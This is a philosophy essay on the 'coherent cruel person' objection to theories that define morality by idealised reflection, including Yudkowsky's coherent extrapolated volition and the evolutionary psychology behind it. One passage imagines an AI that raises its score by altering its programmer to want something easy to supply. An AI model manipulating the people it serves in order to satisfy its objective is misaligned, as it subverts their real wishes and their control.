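# Psychopathy as an objection to accounts of morality based on idealised reflection

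## Theories that define morality by what we would want on reflection

On idealised-reflection accounts of morality, what is right or good depends on what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through properly. Supporters accept that people often want the wrong thing. They explain the mistake as a difference between what a person wants now and what the same person would want on reflection, so they do not need a moral order that exists apart from anyone's wishes. The idea goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. John Rawls, Richard Hare and many other twentieth-century philosophers held some form of it, usually as an account of what is good for a person.

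One objection to defining morality by what we would want on reflection is that it seems to require approving of some cruelty. Someone who has no empathy and enjoys hurting people might learn every relevant fact, reason without mistakes, examine his own motives, and still want to hurt them.

Theories that define morality by what we would want on reflection start from extrapolation, which means working out what a person would want if they knew more or reflected better. People do this for each other every day. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, gives an example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none left, but there is lemonade, so you bring that, because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. You took your picture of your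 friend's mind, corrected one belief in it, and worked out what they would then want.

### Why theorists do not stop at actual wishes

A subjective account of well-being starts from the claim that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it (Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). Her desire does not merely point to a goodness that was already there. Such an account is appealing partly because it avoids an objection raised on Arbital. If rightness were a kind of tag fixed to certain acts, it would be hard to see how our brains could detect the tags, how evolution could have made us care about them, or why we ought to care.

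People's current desires make a poor standard, though. In a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous co-author crazy88 describes someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. Sobel gives milder examples. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the marriage would make her miserable, and a man has no desire to try pineapple, which he has never tasted but would love.

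People form preferences in haste as well as in ignorance. In one of Arbital's examples, a man wants revenge on a rival family but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation over time. Preferences can also be inconsistent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so whichever topping arrives, the diner would rather have another. Experiments in behavioural economics have found circular preferences like these in real people.

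Full information fixes much of this but has an odd side effect. It may be good for you to look up when a film starts, but a fully informed version of you would not want to, because they would already know. Several philosophers therefore ask what the ideal self would advise the actual self to do, and their theories are called ideal advisor theories. The definitions that crazy88 collects show how much the details vary. In 1971, Rawls defined a person's good as the plan they would choose after careful reflection on the facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. In 1982, John Harsanyi required all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, which is more open to interpretation.

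David Enoch doubts that subjectivists can justify these improvements to our desires. As Sobel reports, Enoch compares them to maintaining a watch. We clean a watch and charge its battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to match it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, cleaning it could not make the reading more correct. Enoch argues that subjectivists who improve desires must therefore either be assuming a right answer that the improved desires track, or be adjusting the procedure until they like the results. He exempts theorists who openly offer to revise our ordinary concept of value, and Sobel points out that many subjectivists do this. Sobel also replies that information lets a person respond to an option as it really is. Similarly, someone running a careful ice-cream tasting has people cleanse their palates and changes the order of the flavours, without any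 view about which flavour ought to win.

That seems a fair answer for information, but it would be harder to give for kindness, which a theorist might be tempted to add to the ideal conditions when faced with a cruel person.

### What extrapolation changes

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the theory extrapolates a person in three ways, which Arbital lists. Critics have raised the psychopathy objection against this version.

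One way to idealise people is to give them more knowledge, both of plain facts and of an action's consequences. The juice and bleach examples are of this kind.

Extrapolation also has the person consider more arguments and become better at telling valid ones from invalid ones. The would-be avenger's long talk is an example. Yudkowsky's scheme has to exclude some inputs, because they might change a mind in the way that a drug does. One example on Arbital is a rotating pattern of pixels that hijacks the viewer's brain. Extrapolation has to keep to the conditions that the person would endorse as distinguishing a valid argument from one that merely changes his mind.

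The remaining direction is more self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. Arbital's example is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motives are kind. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Arbital notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self get to control which others, but does not answer it.

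Nothing on this list gives a person a concern for others that he lacked. If reflection produces one, it must come from the facts, the arguments, or something he finds in himself.

### Whose reflection counts

The theories also differ over whose improved wishes settle the matter, and four versions are worth keeping apart.

An agent-indexed version defines rightness relative to the person who acts: *x is right for S if and only if S, fully informed and reflective, would want S to do x.* Peter Railton's 1986 account of a person's good has the same form, though he did not offer it as a definition of moral rightness. Railton identified a person's good with what that person would want himself to want if he saw himself and his circumstances fully and vividly and made no errors of reasoning. It is unpleasant but not absurd to admit that cruelty might be good for a cruel man, whereas critics find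 it intolerable to call his cruelty right. The objection therefore has its full force only against a theorist who moves from the person's good to rightness.

A speaker-indexed version defines "right" by the values of the person who uses the word: *"x is right", said by S, is true if and only if S's values as they now are, once extrapolated, favour x.* Yudkowsky's own moral theory, as Arbital presents it, is speaker-indexed. Arbital illustrates why "as they now are" matters with a pill that would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. On an agent-indexed version, if the pill's effect would survive reflection, swallowing it would make the murders right for you. On Yudkowsky's theory it would not, because "right", as you use the word today, refers to what your present mind would arrive at on reflection. The pill would only produce a person who wants to do something other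 than what is right. Similarly, a pill that changes how many apples you believe are on the table does not change the number of apples there.

Arbital acknowledges that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's theory must give up the idea that a valid moral argument could persuade every possible agent. An imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips need not be making any error, and no argument about justice will move it. A related version refers to the values of a group. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines a value as whatever "we" would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and lists who "we" are among the questions the definition raises.

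Convergence versions hold that *x is right if and only if everyone, fully informed and reflective, would want x.* Michael Smith defended such a theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates the condition as the claim that a state of affairs is desirable in itself just in case everyone whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism would desire it. Smith wanted to keep morality from varying with each person's tastes, which such agreement would do. He also thought we could have some confidence that people would agree in this way, which Sobel (1999) disputes in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, a critical paper on Smith's theory, describes the condition as a demand for unanimity, so that a single fully rational dissenter would be enough to defeat it.

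On a pooled version, which requires less than unanimity, *x is the thing to do if and only if the extrapolated wishes of many people, combined by some rule, favour x.* The example critics have argued over most in connection with cruelty is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for what a very advanced AI should aim at.

The ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth defended in 1952, falls outside these four. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) summarises it as the view that an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it, where the observer need not be an improved version of any particular person.

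### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) defines our coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and met several further conditions. He calls this definition poetic, and explains some of the conditions using an imaginary man called Fred.

"Knew more" is meant to cover cases where someone asks for the wrong thing because they lack information. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would not help him. "Thought faster" also includes thinking better. For example, you might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought you would see a simpler way that you would prefer.

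The next condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", matters most for the question of cruelty. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Fred's real motive is hatred, and his explanation is a rationalisation. But he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he would wish, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This result depends on the wish Fred already had, because the condition would give no reason to remove his hatred if he were content with it.

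Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the present person. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, medium if he would first need extended education and argument (as in the case of Steve), and long if the present Fred would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky also asks us to imagine that we "had grown up farther together". People grow up among other people, and he wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them nicer. He is not asking what a person would become after making all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

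Under the remaining conditions, CEV acts on people's wishes only to the extent that they cohere, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from a majority vote. It counts only the desires that a person would want it to count, and interprets the result as people would want it interpreted. Arbital says more plainly that the AI would do what most existing humans would predictably want in common if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. For example, it would stop anyone from turning people into paperclips, but it would not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

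CEV also differs in purpose from the theories philosophers usually defend. An ideal advisor theory defines value, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case, however far-fetched. On crazy88's reading, extrapolating an individual's wishes as a step towards CEV is a way for an AI to find out what that person values, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. An imaginary counterexample could therefore refute a definition of value but leave the technique usable. An objection to CEV depends much more on whether people like the one in the example exist.

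### The person in the example

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation, and most measures of it also include impulsive or antisocial conduct. Sadism, which is taking pleasure in other people's suffering, is a distinct but correlated trait. The philosophers' example, the coherent cruel person, has both traits. He is also informed, consistent and reflective, which neither trait implies, and he still values the suffering of others. The example requires sadism as well as callousness because a man who was merely indifferent to pain would have no standing wish to cause it.

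Suppose that he wants to torture a stranger, and that no amount of reflection would change this.

| Version | Whose reflective wishes count | What its holder must say about him |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-indexed | His own | Torturing the stranger is right for him, even if it would be wrong for almost anyone else. |
| Speaker-indexed | Those of whoever is speaking | A speaker whose reflective values oppose cruelty can truly call the torture wrong. If he calls it right, and means what his own values favour, he also speaks truly. |
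| Convergence | Everyone's | The torture is not right, since others would not want it. But sparing the stranger is not right either, unless he has failed to reflect fully after all. |
| Pooled | Those of many people together | His wish goes in with the rest. The verdict depends on what the others want, how strongly they want it, and the rule for combining them. |

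## The case that a coherent cruel person refutes these theories

Philosophers usually call the coherent cruel person Caligula, after the Roman emperor. Allan Gibbard (1999) imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of lectures by the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Sharon Street, whose theory seems to permit what this Caligula does, developed the example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a theory close to Street's and calls the case a famous counterexample to it.

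Gibbard's Caligula aims at other people's suffering without being confused, ill or badly informed, as the historical Caligula, who had a reputation for sadism, may have been. He makes no logical errors, and he knows exactly what his victims feel, which is part of the attraction. None of his other values conflicts with his cruelty, and he is content to be the man he is. Extrapolation therefore has no error or inner conflict to correct. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, planned to kill Steve out of hatred but already believed that hatred was a bad reason to kill. Caligula could also read a printout of his own emotions with satisfaction, whereas the campaigner against green shoes would have disliked the bitterness he found in himself.

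It is easy to make the coherent cruel person milder by accident when describing him. A similar problem arises with the character who gives Street's article its title, a man invented by the British philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he does not mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Street argued that he looks less irrational once we fill in the details. Perhaps some strange evolutionary history has left him detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that such a man does not really suffer on Tuesdays, so he no longer has the puzzling preference. Chappell proposed offering him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, which a machine would make feel exactly as it would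 on any other day, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would seem as irrational as ever.

A similar test applies to Caligula. Suppose someone offers him a drug that would give him all the pleasure of torturing a person, with no victim. If he takes it, he wanted the pleasure, and telling him about the drug may be enough to make him harmless. For the example to work, he must turn it down because he values the suffering itself, not just the enjoyment he gets from cruelty.

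### The argument in steps

The objection works best against theories that make rightness, or a person's reasons for acting, depend on that person's own reflective values.

1. There could be a person who aims at other people's suffering for its own sake.
2. Full information, faultless reasoning and complete self-knowledge could leave that aim in place.
3. If they did, the theory would imply that his cruelty is right, or that it is what he has most reason to do.
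4. His cruelty is not right, and it is not what he has most reason to do.
5. So the theory is false.

The argument mentions reasons as well as rightness because Street is a constructivist about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivists as holding that normative truths, if there are any, do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises Street's version as the view that something is a reason for me to act if my judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of my other judgments about reasons. Caligula judges that a victim's agony is a reason to carry on, and nothing else he believes about reasons counts against it. One could accept this and still call the torture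 wrong, provided that "wrong" does not refer to the agent's own reasons. But Caligula would then be acting wrongly and have no reason to stop, a conclusion only slightly easier to accept than that the torture is right.

Defenders of such a theory must reject one of the premises. Those who appeal to a shared human psychology can grant that a mind like Caligula's is possible, but they deny that a human being would keep his aim after reflection. Kantians such as Korsgaard deny that any agent would keep it, because they think that certain moral values, such as respect for human dignity, come with being an agent. Smith also looks for a way to criticise an intrinsic desire (a desire for something for its own sake) on rational grounds. He now thinks that his answer in *The Moral Problem* was wrong and that a better one lies in the nature of agency.

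Other theorists accept that Caligula could keep his aim after ideal reflection, but deny that anything follows about what is right. If only the approval of an impartial or psychologically normal judge matters, Caligula's does not count. On a theory that pools everyone's wishes, his are only a few among many. On a speaker-indexed theory, people with ordinary values speak truly when they call his cruelty wrong, whatever he would say about it. Street and other Humean constructivists, who think that no value is common to all possible agents, instead accept that Caligula could have reason to torture.

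If Caligula dissents, a convergence theory implies that neither torturing the victim nor sparing them is right. To refute such a theory, the argument needs a different fourth premise, namely that sparing the victim is right.

### Why it does not help that such people are rare

*Objectivity and Truth* reports Street's point that Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, and that actual human beings are unlikely to meet such a strict condition. This is a good reason not to treat the example as a description of any real torturer. But her theory still applies to anyone who did meet the condition, and critics think that what it implies about such a person is false.

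A theory of what rightness consists in has to hold in every possible case. Suppose someone proposed that the correct answer to a sum just is whatever a pocket calculator displays. This proposal would be wrong about what correctness is even if every calculator in the world worked properly, because it implies that if one broke and displayed 5 for two plus two, 5 would be the correct answer.

Someone buying calculators for a school, by contrast, has good reason to ask how many are faulty. Coherent extrapolated volition is more like this purchase, so if hardly anyone would still want to be cruel after reflection, that may be a good defence of it. But it would not defend the claim that Caligula's own reflective wishes determine what is right for him.

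A theorist can try to rely on the rarity of such people by defining "right" in terms of only what actual human beings would want on reflection. An imaginary Caligula is then irrelevant. But the theorist still has to hope that no real person resembles him too closely, and a critic can object to the narrower definition itself.

### The objection from luck

If every human being would turn against cruelty after enough reflection, the narrowed theory correctly implies that torture is wrong, but that result depends on how people happen to have turned out. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. If these people would still endorse the killings after full reflection, a theory built on reflective human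 values seems to imply that the killings would be right.

Some theorists accept that reasons are contingent in this way. Kenneth Walden quotes Street's description of reasons as depending on "contingently given, evaluative starting points". If someone's starting points give him no concern for other people's suffering, and nothing else he values leads him to care about it, this view gives no ground for saying he has a reason to ease it.

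Yudkowsky has a reply to this objection. When a commenter on his blog remarked that he would have thought whichever moral outlook he ended up with was the best, Yudkowsky answered that he would have thought it "frooter", and that he would have been correct. "Frooter" is his invented word for whatever property he would then be tracking, which is not the same as being better. Our word "wrong" would still apply to the killings in Darwin's hive, even if nobody there would ever think so, just as it would still apply to murder if we took the pill that makes murder seem right.

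This removes the implication that the killings would be right, but it still implies that neither we nor the hive's inhabitants would be making a mistake. We would have different standards, and ours would be kinder only by an accident of ancestry. A critic may also say that torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, regardless of the psychology of the people judging it. The theorist has a better answer to this objection. When we reflect, we condemn the victim's agony, and the theory needs our psychology only to explain why "wrong" refers to our standard and not to another. But this answer will not satisfy someone who thinks that the hive is mistaken.

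### Chappell's objection to Yudkowsky

In 2008 Chappell raised a different objection to Yudkowsky's theory. In his blog post *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky had tried to explain "should" in terms of what a certain mental procedure feels like to the person running it. Chappell asked how two people could disagree if the theory were true. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it is not. If Bob's statement is true if and only if Bob's own morality prohibits abortion, Sally can agree that it does, and the two would not actually be disagreeing.

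Yudkowsky replied, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), that Bob does not automatically know what his morality prohibits. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can experience. He may define a person badly because he is confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may still be influencing his judgment, though he now rejects that influence. Or he may believe that God's word settles moral questions, a belief he would abandon if he understood the universe better. Sally can therefore disagree with Bob about what his morality would prohibit once he had worked it out. If her morality is similar enough to his, they are disagreeing about the same question.

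Chappell liked this as an account of everyday disagreement. In the comments below the post, he raised the harder case of people who are "irrevocably unreasonable". Suppose that Bob's view of abortion conflicts with other things he claims, and that nothing short of brain surgery could make him see it. Chappell says Bob is still mistaken. But if Yudkowsky defines Bob's morality as what Bob would come to believe after hearing various facts and arguments, Bob's stubbornly held view will be part of that morality, and the theory cannot count it as an error.

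Unlike Caligula, who reasons well, Bob reasons badly, so Yudkowsky can reply that extrapolation could improve Bob's reasoning as well as inform him. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Yudkowsky says that extrapolation should mean something more robust than whatever a superintelligence could talk you into. But he would need to say what counts as better reasoning. If the standards have to be ones that Bob would endorse, a stubborn enough Bob may endorse none that expose his mistake. If they are the correct standards whether or not he endorses them, the theory relies on a norm that does not come from anybody's wishes. Chappell could then ask why there should be such norms for reasoning but none for what people aim at. This objection is close to Enoch's complaint about cleaning the watch.

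Yudkowsky holds that a machine devoted to making paperclips and a machine devoted to making pencils do not disagree about anything, but are just different processes. He thinks it extreme to say this of another human being, but he allows that some psychopaths might be beyond persuasion even in principle. If Caligula is one of them, then on Yudkowsky's view he and we have no moral disagreement, even if we argue. Chappell takes it as given that people can disagree even when no argument could persuade one of them, and he calls denying this "a hefty bullet to bite". The problem may be less serious than that suggests, since we could still truly call the torture wrong and stop it, although we could not say that Caligula had got the answer wrong.

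### The realist's diagnosis

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone wants or would want. They can accept the whole argument. On their view, Caligula is possible and reflection would leave him as he is, but he is still wrong, because the wrongness of cruelty never depended on his attitudes or ours. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded from this that only realism supports our conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere, so realism must be the more plausible view even if it cannot answer Street's questions about moral knowledge.

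That seems too quick, because if the Kantians are right that no consistent agent could value torture, they can keep the conviction without accepting the realist's kind of moral facts. The Caligula example may refute some theories that define morality by reflection, but the realist still has to show that his own theory is better than the remaining ones.

Parfit argued that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else they want. He thought that a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays is irrational, even though his preferences are consistent. If so, being rational takes more than consistency. But this example concerns a man's own pain, and Caligula may be perfectly sensible about his. A realist therefore needs a further argument to show that Caligula's cruelty to others is irrational.

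Chappell made a similar point about belief in reply to a commenter called Carl. Chappell had claimed that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. Carl objected that this only moves the problem, since a superintelligent pencil-maker with a superb understanding of human ethics would count as unreasonable merely for not sharing Chappell's starting points. Chappell answered that he was not defining "reasonable" to suit himself, and that he probably fell short of it too. His example was a counterinductivist, who expects the future to break with the past. The more often bread has nourished him, the more confident he is that the next loaf will poison him. Even if he revises his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given where he started, he is still unreasonable. Chappell concludes that good thinking is subject to norms beyond consistency, and he supposes that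 moral norms are among them. He said that there are brute facts about what is reasonable, and that explanation has to stop somewhere.

The counterinductivist example is hard to fault, but a brute fact about bread does not make a brute fact about cruelty much easier to believe in. The realist has to explain why anyone should care about such facts, especially as Caligula could learn of them and carry on as before. He also has to explain how we know them. Davies (2015) summarises Street's "Darwinian dilemma" for realists, most of whom accept that natural selection greatly influenced what humans value. If selection had no connection with the independent moral facts, our values could match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If there was a connection, the realist presumably has to say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive. Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that people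 who cared for their children and cooperated with their neighbours left more descendants, whether or not there were any moral truths to grasp.

A realist might compare morality with mathematics, where we also seem to know independent facts using brains with a messy evolutionary history. The comparison would help more if moral beliefs, like mathematical ones, had practical successes that were hard to explain unless the beliefs were true. Without such successes, luck is a problem for the realist too. If we had evolved like Darwin's hive-bees, we would feel as sure of our duties as we do now, and on the realist's view we would be wrong.

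## The answer from a shared human psychology

Yudkowsky does not believe in the independent moral facts that realists defend, but he also denies that cruelty becomes right if a cruel man would still want it on reflection. He relies on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, about language, is that "right" refers to a fixed standard, the one the speaker's own values would develop into on reflection, and that a psychopath's wishes cannot change it. The second, about human beings, is that nearly all of them, he thinks, have much the same standard.

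Either claim could be true without the other. If every person on Earth had different values, "right" could still name a fixed standard whenever you used it, though hardly anyone else would mean the same by it. And people could share their values even if Yudkowsky were wrong about what the word means. The claim about language answers the objection by denying that something is right because Caligula would want it on reflection. Yudkowsky uses the claim about people to argue that few human beings, if any, would turn out like Caligula.

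### A fixed standard

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky points out that a word like "sexy" can work in two ways. If it depends on the observer, we have to name one before we can say whether someone is sexy. But a speaker can also use the word for one particular taste, and then other people's tastes don't affect whether what he says is true. Yudkowsky thinks "right" works in the second way. When he asks whether an act is right, he is asking about things like whether the child survived, whether anyone else died, and whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, not whether the person who did it approved. So the pill that makes murder seem right would change what he wanted but not what was right.

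Yudkowsky (2008), in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* and the discussion below it, gives a test for telling a moral judgment from a personal preference. Suppose he chooses rocky road ice cream over praline because he likes walnuts more than almonds. If he came to prefer almonds, it would be right for him to choose praline, so the original choice rested on his preference. But hardly anyone would say that if he came to enjoy hurting people, it would be right for him to hurt them. The same goes for a psychopath who has enjoyed it all his life.

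The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a short summary of the theory: "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using the example of an imaginary AI whose goal is, roughly, to give its programmer what he wants. The AI scores an outcome by multiplying the amount of a thing that exists by how strongly the programmer wants it. If what he wants now is hard to make, the AI can get a higher score by altering him to strongly want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then making a lot of it. None of us would regard this as a success, although the programmer would have exactly what he wanted.

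Yudkowsky compares this AI to a calculator that works out only what it will itself display, so it can never be wrong. He thinks people are like an ordinary calculator, except that they have no access to their own circuits, so they cannot write down the full question they are asking when they ask what is right.

In this theory, reflection still helps a person find out what his standard requires, because the standard includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. But reflection does not make the answer correct, any more than working through a long division does. The theory improves on Ord's summary in cases where someone has tampered with the speaker, but it makes much less difference to Caligula. He too has a fixed standard, nobody has tampered with him, and his values as they stand would lead him, on reflection, to approve of torture.

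Manon de Gaillande, commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Inseparably Right*, reported not caring about some of the things most people care about, and trying to behave as if sharing their morals, though the effort felt "tacked on". The post gave de Gaillande no reason to adopt those morals in earnest, because the same reasoning would suit any values. One could tell a machine built to make paperclips that "good" means making paperclips, and it would have no reason to stop. Another commenter, Roko, complained that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person then alive. Yudkowsky replied that his theory was "real and objective, just not universal".

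That description seems accurate. The theory lets an ordinary speaker condemn cruelty without referring to what the cruel person thinks, and it was never meant to give the cruel person a motive to stop. But if Roko's six billion standards differed much, people arguing about right and wrong would seldom be talking about the same thing.

### An argument with a psychopath

Suppose Anna tells Victor, a psychopath, that it would be wrong to torture a stranger. Victor says there is nothing wrong with it. Anna asks whether he realises how much it would hurt, and he says that he does and that this is why he wants to do it. When she insists that it is wrong, he replies that it is wrong by her standards but not by his.

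Whether Anna and Victor disagree depends on what Victor's values would be if he worked them out, which neither of them can observe directly. If he would condemn the torture after hearing the right arguments, he is mistaken about his own standard and Anna is right about it. In that case they have an ordinary disagreement, and more talking might settle it.

But Victor might still approve. Then "wrong" means one thing when Anna says it and another when Victor does, and both have said something true. They are talking past each other, although it will not feel that way to either of them. Bob, in the imaginary dispute about abortion in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, recognises that this could be true of him and Sally: "We would agree that we have a disagreement, but we would both be wrong." One commenter wondered whether people usually have this distinction in mind when they call some wrongdoers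 immoral and others amoral.

Victor could also have said, "I know it's wrong, but I don't care." He learned the word "wrong" from people like Anna and would naturally use it as they do. In that case, he and Anna agree that the torture is wrong and differ only in what they want to happen. On a speaker-indexed theory, he can say this only by using Anna's standard instead of his own, much as an atheist might call a certain kind of meat unclean.

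Even when Anna and Victor mean different things, they are still in conflict, since she wants the stranger left alone. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, and one of them is a psychopath who insists on all of it. Yudkowsky says in *The Meaning of Right* that fairness is still a third of the pie each, whatever the psychopath thinks. The three may be able to reach a peaceful bargain without agreeing on values. Similarly, courts send violent criminals to prison without first having to win a moral argument with them.

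Anna cannot know whether Victor has misjudged his own values or has different ones. Yudkowsky's Sally proposes treating the question as shared until somebody proves otherwise. That policy is sensible if human beings are very alike.

### Why complex machinery becomes universal

Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that people are alike is genetic. He explains it in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), and elsewhere he refers readers to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides for the outlook behind it. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides tried to explain how there could be one human nature when each person differs genetically from everyone else in tens of thousands of ways.

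If a gene B helps its carrier only when gene A is also present, natural selection hardly favours B while A is rare, because most people who inherit B get nothing from it. A therefore has to spread first, through some benefit of its own. Once nearly everyone has A, nearly everyone who inherits B benefits from it, so B spreads too. A gene C that depends on both can then spread in the same way. Complex biological machinery builds up like this over a very long time, with each new part depending on parts that almost the whole species already has. The later genes also make the earlier ones harder to change, because a change that would have improved A on its own may now stop B and C from working.

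Sexual reproduction makes it very unlikely that a minority could have a complete working set of genes that everyone else lacked. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each of them independently occurs in one person in ten, the chance of having all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Even a person who had all six would pass on only about half of them to each child. Tooby and Cosmides point out that real organs need far more genes, often hundreds or thousands.

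Tooby and Cosmides explain why the different organs of men and women are not a counterexample. Almost all of the genes for both sets of organs are present in everyone, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set of genes the embryo uses. If only women carried the genes for building a uterus, and only men carried the genes for male organs, their children would inherit a jumble of the two.

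So people vary, but within a common design. Stomachs differ in size and shape, but everyone has one, and it connects to the same organs. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason to expect anything different of the mind, whose machinery is at least as intricate. Yudkowsky adds evidence from anthropology, citing Donald Brown's list of things so common to human societies that anthropologists hardly bother to report them, such as storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. Yudkowsky also says that people in every known culture use the same facial expressions for joy, fear, disgust and several other emotions, though psychologists still dispute how uniform these expressions are.

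Larry D'Anna, another commenter on *Inseparably Right*, applied the argument to morality. He reasoned that our concern with right and wrong depends on intricate evolved machinery, which all human beings should therefore share in nearly the same form. In his view, people reach different moral conclusions because they have considered different arguments or confused morality with local custom.

### What the genetic argument leaves open

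The genetics alone can't support D'Anna's conclusion, because two people with the same machinery may want different things. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* imagined a machine that makes as many copies as possible of whatever object it is first given. Two such machines with identical designs will pursue different goals if one is given a paperclip and the other a pencil. Experience might likewise give people with similar brains different lasting values. Selfishness raises a related problem, because everyone could have the same inner rule, "look after yourself first", and following it would set them against each other.

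A shared human nature need not be kind, either. Tooby and Cosmides believe that all humans have a complex mechanism for regulating aggression. Yudkowsky reported that Michael Vassar had tried to persuade him to worry more that most people might be selfish. If most people are selfish, psychopaths would be less unusual than we like to think, and learning that we share their nature would not reassure us.

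Tooby and Cosmides also allow for considerable variation between people. Single genes can adjust a universal mechanism, so that one person angers more easily than another. The adjustment can be so large that the mechanism seems to be missing. Two people may have the same experiences with snakes and the same mechanism for producing a phobia, yet only one develops it, because the other has a higher threshold for triggering it. They suggest imagining a population of identical people, each of whom receives 10,000 microscopic brain lesions in random places and a few larger ones. Someone might therefore have all the ordinary machinery of compassion, but with a threshold so high that almost nothing triggers it.

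Childhood experiences can change the settings too. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that violent treatment early in life may indicate to a child's developing mind that violence will be useful in its society, and that some of the resulting changes may be irreversible. Two people with the same genes could then become very different adults without either having a psychological defect.

The exception most relevant to psychopathy is a strategy that succeeds only while it is rare. Suppose birds learn to look for whichever colour of moth is most common, brown or green. The rarer colour survives better and spreads until the birds switch to hunting it, so the population keeps both. Cheating might work in the same way among people. A few cheats could do very well in a trusting society, but they would do badly if they became so common that nobody trusted anyone. Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection could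 preserve different personalities in this way. The cheats' strategy could not depend on a large set of genes that other people lacked, because sexual reproduction would break up the set. But everybody could carry the genes for both strategies, and a single genetic switch or some feature of the environment could determine which one a person followed.

They would want a good deal of evidence before accepting any particular case. The type should involve several traits that vary together in a way that makes sense as a strategy, as aggressiveness does with size and strength. Its advantage must shrink as it becomes more common, and the resulting balance should match the proportions found in the population. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed all three tests. The later evidence bears on whether psychopathy is a strategy of this sort or a kind of damage. If it is a strategy,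 the genetic argument does not count against it, because everyone would carry the programme and only some people would run it.

A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* thought that the genetic argument exaggerated even its central step. If one person in five has gene A, selection favours gene B a fifth as strongly as it would if everybody had A, but B can still spread, provided it doesn't harm people who lack A. This objection seems correct for two genes but is much weaker for a long chain of them. Six independent genes, each carried by 20 per cent of people, would occur together in only about one person in 16,000.

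Kaj Sotala, a contributor to LessWrong, argued that human minds differ in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a summary of a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment some 50,000 years ago. But they argue that simpler changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects. A Russian scientist turned wild foxes into animals that enjoyed human company in only forty years of selective breeding. Species can also lose a complex adaptation much faster than they can develop one. Fish in dark caves, for example, go blind within a few thousand years. The book is mainly about differences between human populations, and many of its claims about them are highly contentious. The psychopathy objection depends only on the narrower point that small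 genetic changes can have large effects on temperament.

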